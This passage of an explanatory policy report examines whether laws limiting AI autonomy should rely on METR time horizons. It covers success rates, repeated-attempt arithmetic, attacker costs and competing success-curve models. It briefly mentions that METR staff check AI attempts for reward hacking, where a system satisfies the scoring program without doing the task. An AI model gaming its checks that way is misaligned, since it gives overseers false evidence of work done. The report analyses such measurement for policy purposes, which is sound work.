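# Should unreliable success on long tasks count toward legal limits on AI autonomy?

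## Time horizons, success rates and repeated attempts

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would limit systems by the length of the tasks they can finish without supervision. They rely on a measure from AI testing called the time horizon, which rates a system's ability by how long the tasks it can do take skilled humans. A rule built on this measure must also set a success rate, because an AI system may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a statute restricts any system with "40-hour autonomy", and a system finishes a 40-hour task once in twenty attempts during testing. The system can do the work, but not reliably. A court could not decide whether the statute applies unless the drafters had specified how often a system must succeed.

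### What the terms mean

An attempt is one try by an AI system at one task, which testers score as a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It can describe a single task or an average over many tasks, and the two can differ widely. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the non-profit testing organisation METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an average success rate of 5% on 40-hour tasks could mean a 5% chance of success on each task, or near-certain success on one task in twenty and no chance on the others.

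One success in twenty attempts also gives an imprecise estimate of the true success rate on a single task, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25%.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which testers predict that a system will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. A lower rate gives a longer horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% and about 15 minutes for 80%. Both figures come from one fitted line, the success curve, which shows how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The part of the curve beyond the 50% horizon, where success is occasional, is the tail. If a system succeeds on 5% of its attempts at 40-hour tasks, those tasks are far out in its tail.

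METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so 40 hours on this scale does not mean that a system works alone for 40 hours. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. It also does not add small jobs together to get a longer horizon. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could split them among many workers. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so its published horizons cannot support a 40-hour limit.

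### Autonomy thresholds and tool AI

An autonomy threshold is a level of unsupervised ability at which a law or safety policy imposes duties or a ban. A threshold written in hours is based on ability, which is different from autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to act without user involvement, and treats this as a choice they can make separately from capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) also distinguishes the freedom people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it. A system may have broad permissions and do badly on long tasks, while a highly capable one works under close supervision. An hours-based threshold would cover the capable system because of what it could do unsupervised.

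Policy writing often does not distinguish between these ideas. The Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025) presented METR's 50% horizon to policymakers as a way to quantify autonomy. It warned of heightened security risks once systems handle tasks of four hours or more, and of greater risks at twelve hours, but its discussion of those risks gave no success rate for either length.

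The demand for a measurable limit comes largely from advocates of tool AI, meaning AI that stays narrow or under human direction. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, an essay against building general systems that act on their own, argues that the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and capability. It would prohibit that combination and allow most other systems, with more care where two of the properties coincide. Enforcing such a prohibition requires a limit that inspectors can check. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argued that it is a poor guide to agents whose abilities come mainly from computation used after training. *Engineering the future* would also require guarantees limiting what any autonomous system can do, each consisting of a probability and a reason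 to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes tiers of regulation that depend partly on autonomy. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills on the issue in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that must be consistent.

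Both follow from the success rate on the task, p, if p stays fixed and the attempts are independent. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. Independence allows these probabilities to be multiplied, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

By the same reasoning, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds on all three attempts only about 42% of the time.

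For a 95% chance of at least one success (pass@k = 0.95), (1 − p)^k must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). A success rate of p = 10% therefore requires 29 attempts, and p = 1% requires 299. For small p, 3/p gives nearly the same answer.

| Success rate on one task | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Average attempts per success | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
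|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1.25 | 51% |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 29 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 59 | 20 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 0.0001% |

If the system in the opening example has a true success rate of 5%, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 more attempts and a 95% chance in 59.

These figures hold for one task. Feeding an averaged success rate into the formula overstates the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu describe a mix of tasks, three-quarters with a success rate of 20% and one-quarter with a rate of 80%, for an average of 35%. With five attempts per task, applying the formula to the average predicts at least one success on 88% of tasks. Applying it to each group separately and then averaging across all tasks gives 75%. Most of the shortfall comes from the harder tasks, where all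 five attempts fail about a third of the time.

The expected cost per success follows from the same assumptions. Let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the process then starts again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If an attempt costs c on average, failures included, the expected cost per success is c/p. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, calculates this for two of its own challenges in *When Success Rates Mislead*. On a challenge involving misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, which required exploiting a known software flaw and moving between machines inside a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular says evaluators typically make a few dozen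 or a hundred attempts. With that many attempts, a 1.7% success rate would rest on one or two successes, so these dollar figures are rough.

The average number of attempts needed for one success, 1/p, is also a poor guide to how many to budget for. When the success rate p is low, someone who pays for exactly 1/p attempts has more than a one-in-three chance that they all fail.

Whether a cost per success is too high depends on who is paying. Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what the expert would have cost. If each attempt at a 40-hour task cost a tenth of the expert's pay, about $574, a 5% success rate would bring the average cost per success to about $11,500, twice the expert's pay. An ordinary employer would then hire the expert, but a criminal who cannot find a willing expert might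 pay the higher price.

### When the arithmetic describes real harm

The formula is informative about danger only if attempts take few resources, they are independent, someone can recognise a success, and a failure neither alerts anyone nor uses up the opportunity.

Whether an attacker can afford repeated attempts depends on the cost of each attempt, the success rate and the attacker's budget. At a 5% success rate, each success costs an average of $2 if an attempt costs ten cents, and $2,000 if an attempt costs $100. Successes on long tasks tend to cost more because the success rate falls with length while each attempt takes more computation and time. Milletarì and Kundu note that retries can be undesirable on long tasks for this reason. But prices fall over time. Irregular points out that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, which would let poorer attackers afford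 to use a system even if its success rate stayed the same.

Multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that the attempts are independent. They are not independent when a single cause makes every attempt fail, such as a necessary step that the system never tries. The twenty-ninth attempt is then no more likely to succeed than the first, and the money spent on the attempts after the first is wasted. A later section covers the evidence on how far real attempts depart from independence.

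A person who makes sixty attempts also has to know which one worked. A task is checkable if someone can recognise success at low cost and with confidence, and so discard the failures. Success at hacking is often checkable. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), notes that a successful exploit gives the attacker clear feedback, which also helps in improving the system. It also reports that about $36 of computing was enough to raise an agent's success rate on one set of hacking exercises by over 40%. Research reports are harder to check. Anthropic's guide warns that experts may disagree over whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that longer, more open-ended work leaves more room for mistakes. If checking an attempt costs v, the cost per success rises to (c + v)/p. Checking errors do more damage when success is rare. If 5% of attempts succeed, and a check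 catches every real success but wrongly passes one failure in twenty, only about half of the outputs that pass are real successes.

The remaining condition is that the attacker can keep trying after a failure. Irregular describes attackers who can try many systems at once, whose failures leave the target unchanged and who face few consequences. A state-backed group working against one live system is in a different position, because a failed attempt can alert defenders, bring legal or political fallout, or permanently close that line of attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender detects each failure with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to p / (p + (1 − p)d). That is about 34% when p is 5% and d is 10%. If the defender always shuts the attacker out by the third failure, a 5% success rate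 per attempt gives the attacker at most a 14% chance.

Laboratory success rates rarely reflect this last condition. Kwa and colleagues say very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, and Irregular warns that test environments often lack the active defences and monitoring of live systems.

### Two positions on the cutoff

The case for a cutoff of 50% or 80% begins with practical usefulness. If a system fails nineteen times in twenty, someone has to check everything it produces and usually redo the job, so in practice it has not replaced 40 hours of human work. METR cautions that even its own headline measure, the 50% horizon, does not show that people can delegate tasks of that length, and that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stresses that the horizon depends strongly on the required reliability.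 Milletarì and Kundu treat single-attempt success as a central measure of practical performance because users should not have to ask repeatedly. On this view, a law about autonomy should apply to systems that someone could actually leave alone with a long task, and a lower cutoff would burden systems that nobody could rely on. METR also already reports horizons at the 50% and 80% rates. A 50% cutoff can still take danger into account. Kwa and colleagues used the 50% horizon to forecast systems with a one-month horizon, which they thought might have capabilities that threaten catastrophic harm.

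The case for a low cutoff is that, in many settings, an attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. Irregular argues that even a 1% success rate can be a concern if repeated attempts are cheap enough, and that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a model has a slim chance of success at a manageable cost. Repeated failure usually shows that a person lacks a skill, but Irregular holds that a model may have a capability and express it inconsistently, in which case the main remaining barrier is the cost of trying again. It also considers the change from no successes to a few important, because a model that cannot solve a task at any price has reached a real limit, while any success rate above zero has to be judged against what attackers can afford. Under this reasoning, the system that succeeds once in twenty attempts is capable of a 40-hour task for the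 purposes of the statute. A 50% cutoff would leave it unregulated, even though an attacker who could afford 59 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

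## METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

A legislature that chose a 50% or 80% success rate as its cutoff could use METR's existing test, because METR publishes time horizons at both levels. But METR built the measure to track progress across many systems over several years. A court would need to use it to decide whether one system exceeds a legal limit, and a single system's horizon is much less certain than the trend.

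### From timed tasks to a success curve

METR begins with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them. Typical examples are implementing a function and training a classifier, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

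METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An ordinary average would make the lengths about 25% longer. METR leaves out failed attempts because it found that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, and METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

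METR times people who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task means two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

Next, the AI system attempts every task several times. METR describes six attempts per task on its main page and eight as typical in a March 2026 note on its statistical choices. The system works with tools and a supporting program that METR selects on a separate, smaller set of tasks, and each attempt has a limit on computation and time. A program scores the attempts first. Staff then look for reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the scoring program without doing the job, and change the score where they find it, so the success rate depends partly on human judgement.

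The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task doubles the ratio of failures to successes if β is 1, and raises it by about half if β is 0.6.

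METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

### Reading off a horizon

To find the length at which a system succeeds at rate p, set the success rate in the formula equal to p. Rearranging gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and therefore

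p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 20% it is 4. The table gives the formula's results for two hypothetical systems that have the same 50% horizon of four hours but different slopes.

| Success rate | Horizon with a slope of 1 | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 80% | 1 hour | 24 minutes |
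| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 20% | 16 hours | 40 hours |

METR chose 50% as its headline level because it is the easiest to estimate. On tasks near the 50% horizon, a system both succeeds and fails often, so one extra success or failure barely changes the estimate. At very high or very low success rates, the estimate depends on a few unusual results. The slope also drops out of the formula at 50%, although a badly fitted slope can still distort h itself. The 50% level does not mark the point at which a system becomes useful or dangerous. The 80% level has no deeper justification, and METR called it something of an afterthought, included as a check on the main result.

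METR says that it cannot fit a 99% horizon with tasks like its present ones. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, more than the 228 it has for all lengths combined. That number makes sense, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 tasks without a failure about one time in twenty. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to time people on them reliably. Regulators would therefore have no measurement for applying a statute that covered only systems with 99% reliability.

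### One slope for both ends of the curve

Because the curve has only two parameters, METR cannot measure the 80% and 20% horizons independently. The 20% horizon always equals the square of the 50% horizon, divided by the 80% horizon.

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, estimating its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.6, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also imply a 20% horizon of about 52 hours, an extrapolation beyond the longest task in METR's suite.

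METR acknowledges that better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of one hour. Its successor does equally well on short tasks and better on long ones. The fitted curve becomes flatter, with a 50% horizon of six hours and a slope of 0.6, and the 80% horizon falls to 36 minutes. A law restricting systems with an 80% horizon above 45 minutes would cover the older system but exempt the better one.

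Results on short tasks can distort the 50% horizon in the same way. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. A curve with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 predicts that a system will fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts, but real systems sometimes fail trivial tasks more often than that. The fit accounts for those failures by flattening the whole curve. With the same horizon, a slope of 0.6 raises the predicted failure rate to about one in 53.

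In its March 2026 note, METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon METR had measured. METR altered the data so that the system succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although the change only improved the system's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve, including a single slope for all systems, a ceiling of 99.5% on success at even the easiest tasks, and a rolling average that assumes no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the resulting horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's standard curve therefore probably overstates recent systems' 50%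 horizons and understates their 80% horizons, so a law that copied the 50% figures would tend to apply too early, and one that copied the 80% figures would tend to apply too late.

When METR hid whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them, a single slope shared by all systems did best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on all but one of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. A shared slope would simplify the legal choice, because the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system. With a slope of 1, for example, a limit of 10 hours at 80% would cover exactly the same systems as a limit of 40 hours at 50%, so choosing between 50% and 80% would only change the number of hours in the limit.

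Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the flat stretch. A small change in success rate there can shift the horizon by a large factor, so a limit set at an 80% horizon of half an hour would be especially unstable.

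### Systems outgrow the tasks

METR's first set of about 170 tasks soon became too easy. Most had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks, but none longer than 30 hours. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was succeeding so often on the long tasks that few results showed the limit of its abilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. She wrote that the longest tasks are few and more often rely on guesses of how long people take.

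Small changes to the data or method can greatly change such a system's estimated horizon. When METR left out the tasks it has published, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five published tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research exercises. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

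Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's rough correction would cut the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

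METR also found an error in its own calculation, which until 3 March 2026 included an unintended penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If a statute had set a 40-hour limit based on METR's published figures, the correction could have moved a system listed at 48 hours below the limit without any change to the system.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its notice about measurements above 16 hours. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as having ended with that system. For about half a year, a regulator who relied on the chart would have had no horizon for newer releases, the ones most likely to cross a limit.

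METR resumed the measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

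A working week is about 40 hours, so leading systems have reached the limit in this report's opening example. But the article gives no success rate for tasks of that length, and it would be a serious mistake to assume that systems complete them dependably. The human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates. If they are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160.

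Figures at 80% are much lower. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On the companies' real-world tasks, Naam found 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His extrapolations from METR's chart, which are not METR's own measurements, were 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly 11 and 5 hours. The comparison shows how far an 80% limit could diverge from a headline about week-long tasks.

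### The trend is firmer than any single horizon

The rate of growth is more robust than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the chart in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

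AI systems' time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours. An error that doubled every estimate would shift the whole trend line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. METR considers the long-run trend and the forecast based on it its most important results, and says it did not set out to measure any particular system's horizon exactly.

METR's original paper found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used the enlarged suite to estimate a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent systems, close to the November figure. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. METR's original forecast of a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, by 2030 now looks slow, since a 40-hour horizon would reach that length in a little over seven months if growth continued at the same rate.

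If two laws set the same limit in hours, the one that required 80% success would start to apply roughly seven to twelve months after the one that required 50%. METR finds very similar growth trends at both levels. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly eleven times its 80% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would take about a year to grow that much. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon, it would take about seven months.

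### What a law would inherit from METR

Horizons are also shorter for physical tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Even in software, length does not always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR has no explanation for this.

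METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Developers can also train systems directly on work that a program can score, which METR concedes makes it hard to build tests that do not overestimate real-world performance. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, the systems had to design AI evaluations that METR could use, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

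This bias toward checkable work makes METR's horizons too generous for a law meant to identify systems that can replace employees. It is less of a problem for a law meant to prevent harm from repeated attempts, because attackers depend on checkable tasks too. The horizons are still weak evidence about biology or fraud, which METR's tasks do not cover.

Limits in months or years would be harder to interpret. METR points out that most projects of that length require people to work together, while its tasks are all self-contained and none involves a multi-turn exchange with a human. If a system had a three-year horizon, it would therefore be unclear whether it could complete a three-year project alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. A law that limited autonomy to "one month" would have to specify whether that meant work done with or without such feedback.

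A statute could not simply refer to METR's latest figures either. METR warns that they are not a complete record of the most capable systems. It has limited capacity, and it publishes a horizon only once a system is public. In the list it kept after the May notice, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no horizon. A developer could also keep a stronger system for internal use, and that system would never appear on the chart. To cover such systems, a law would have to require testing before deployment and specify who carries it out.

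A legal limit would also have to specify the method, including the tasks, the source of the human times and the shape of the curve. If the slope were fitted separately for each system, developers would have an incentive to leave some failures unfixed. Occasional failures on easy tasks roughly halved Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, so leaving such failures in place would help a developer stay under an 80% limit. Under a 50% limit, the same failures would count against the developer. A shared slope would remove most of this incentive, because one system's results on easy tasks would barely change it.

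Finally, legislators would have to decide how to account for the confidence interval. Under a 40-hour limit at 50%, Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours would exempt it, but its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It would therefore be exempt if regulators had to prove that it exceeded the limit, but covered if developers had to prove that it did not.

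## Success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon

A legal limit set at 50% success on 40-hour tasks would exempt Claude Opus 4.5, because METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025. The system might still finish some 40-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve, extended to 40 hours, gives an average success rate of about 22%, while a simpler curve with the same 50% horizon gives 0.3%. METR had no tasks that long, so the difference comes entirely from assumptions about how success declines on longer tasks.

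### Long tasks as chains of steps

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) derived the simpler curve from the assumption that an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Minutes are counted by how long a human expert would take, however fast the system works. Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so each system has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. It succeeds on 50% of attempts at tasks one half-life long, 25% at two half-lives and 12.5% at three.

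If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate at length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this equal to p and taking logarithms gives

p-horizon = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 10% horizon is 3.3 times as long, and the 1% horizon is 6.6 times as long.

Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, reasoned that a long task is a chain of steps and that failing any step fails the task. If each of N steps succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one step or as six ten-minute steps. Under this model, a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model implies that systems are bad at recovering from their mistakes, because a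 system that noticed and repaired an early error would do better than the model predicts.

Ord drew exponential curves, which have one adjustable parameter, over METR's published results for six systems. He judged that they fit about as well as METR's curves, which have two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exponential curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. He did not run a formal statistical comparison but called for one.

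METR's logistic curve also has a rationale. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online reply to Ord, treats task length as something like an opponent's chess rating. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). This becomes METR's formula if the system's strength is h^β and the task's is t^β, where h is the system's 50% horizon and t is the task's length. On this view, a 40-hour task is a stronger opponent than a 20-hour one, and the chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer.

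### Opus 4.5 at 10% and 1%

In December, METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, so 1/β = ln(10.7)/ln(4) = 1.71.

At a 10% success rate, 1/p − 1 equals 9. Raising 9 to the power 1.71 gives 42.8, and multiplying that by 289 minutes gives a horizon of about 206 hours. At a 1% success rate, 1/p − 1 equals 99, which gives a multiple of about 2,590 and a horizon of about 12,450 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

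Ord's formula calculates horizons at other success rates from the 50% horizon alone. A 50% horizon of 289 minutes gives a 10% horizon of 16 hours (3.32 times as long) and a 1% horizon of 32 hours (6.64 times as long).

| Average success rate | Horizon on METR's logistic curve | Horizon on Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
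| 10% | 206 hours | 16 hours |
| 1% | 12,450 hours | 32 hours |

METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so METR observed neither tail. The logistic 10% horizon is about seven times as long as the longest task, and the 1% horizon is more than 400 times as long. Ord's 10% horizon of 16 hours falls within the suite's range, but in December METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

The logistic formula's estimates for long tasks also depend heavily on the 80% horizon, which reflects how a system does on short tasks. METR found that reasonable changes to its method could double recent systems' 80% horizons. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon had been 54 minutes instead of 27, with the same 50% horizon, the formula would give a 10% horizon of 69 hours instead of 206, and a 1% horizon of about 1,250 hours instead of 12,450.

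In January, METR (2026) revised the December figures using more tasks and put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. The 95% confidence interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. Estimates for other systems changed more, with GPT-5's rising 55% and one version of GPT-4's falling 57%. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

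### Why the tail may be thicker than Ord's model predicts

Ord warned that his half-life model could hold for every task and still fail for the average. Some tasks may be easier than others that take humans the same time, and the average success rate on a mix of easy and hard tasks falls more slowly at long task lengths than it would with any single half-life.

Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is 2.6 hours. A single half-life of 2.6 hours predicts a success rate of 0.5% on 20-hour tasks. The actual average is 12.5%, because the system succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at the easier kind. It has almost no chance on the harder kind. The next section explains why this matters to anyone who can keep trying.

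Gus Hamilton then tested Ord's assumption by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis. Its formula is

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets the length of the tasks a system can handle, and the shape k determines whether its failure rate changes during a task. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the system gets further into the task.

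*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which Ord published in February 2026, reported Hamilton's finding that k was significantly below 1 for every system. This led Ord to abandon his assumption of a constant failure rate. Most values of k were close to 0.6 and had changed little over the years, while systems had improved through changes in λ. Ord concluded that systems do better than his constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. He recommended the Weibull curve over his own model for estimating a 10% horizon.

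With k at 0.6, the 10% horizon is 7.4 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 1% horizon is 23 times as long. For Opus 4.5 in December, that gives a 10% horizon of about 36 hours, a 1% horizon of about 113 hours, and a success rate of about 8% on 40-hour tasks. These figures fall between the two columns of the table.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate (k below 1), because the attempts that last longest are mostly at the easier tasks. A value of k below 1 therefore does not show that a system becomes less likely to fail as it works.

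Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that the logistic fitted slightly better. Ord still leaned slightly towards the Weibull because he had found it more plausible beforehand. The two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and Ord mainly concluded that nobody knows which curve is right at the extremes.

### How people do on long tasks

METR's human testers also fail more often as tasks get longer, but their success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord noted that they succeeded on about half of attempts at 90-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of attempts at 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Hamilton's fit gives humans a k of about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an AI system would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short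 ones.

Human success rates may fall slowly on longer tasks because people are better than AI systems at correcting their earlier mistakes. Ord noted that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, which could also explain the slow decline. Even if each person had a constant failure rate, the combined curve would fall slowly because the strongest people would account for most of the successes on long tasks. METR fits a separate curve for each AI system, so this problem does not affect the AI results.

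*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, used METR's logistic fit for the human testers, which predicts a 50% success rate at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours. Extending the fit to 40 hours gives about 15%. A statute that counted a 40-hour task only at a 50% success rate would therefore require a higher success rate from an AI system than METR's curve predicts for skilled professionals.

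That comparison is weak evidence about what people can do, because METR has said that its testers lacked good incentives to finish long tasks. The essay's estimates of the task length at which human success overtakes each system's depend heavily on this. The estimate was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5. For Opus 4.5, whose slope almost matched the human one, it was 444 billion minutes, a figure the essay warns against taking literally. That estimate fell to 36 minutes when the essay assumed that better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of attempts at 16-hour tasks instead of 22%.

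Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. He had expected its k to be closer to the human value because of the large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI systems. Ord suggested there was too little data on any one system to resolve the question.

### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

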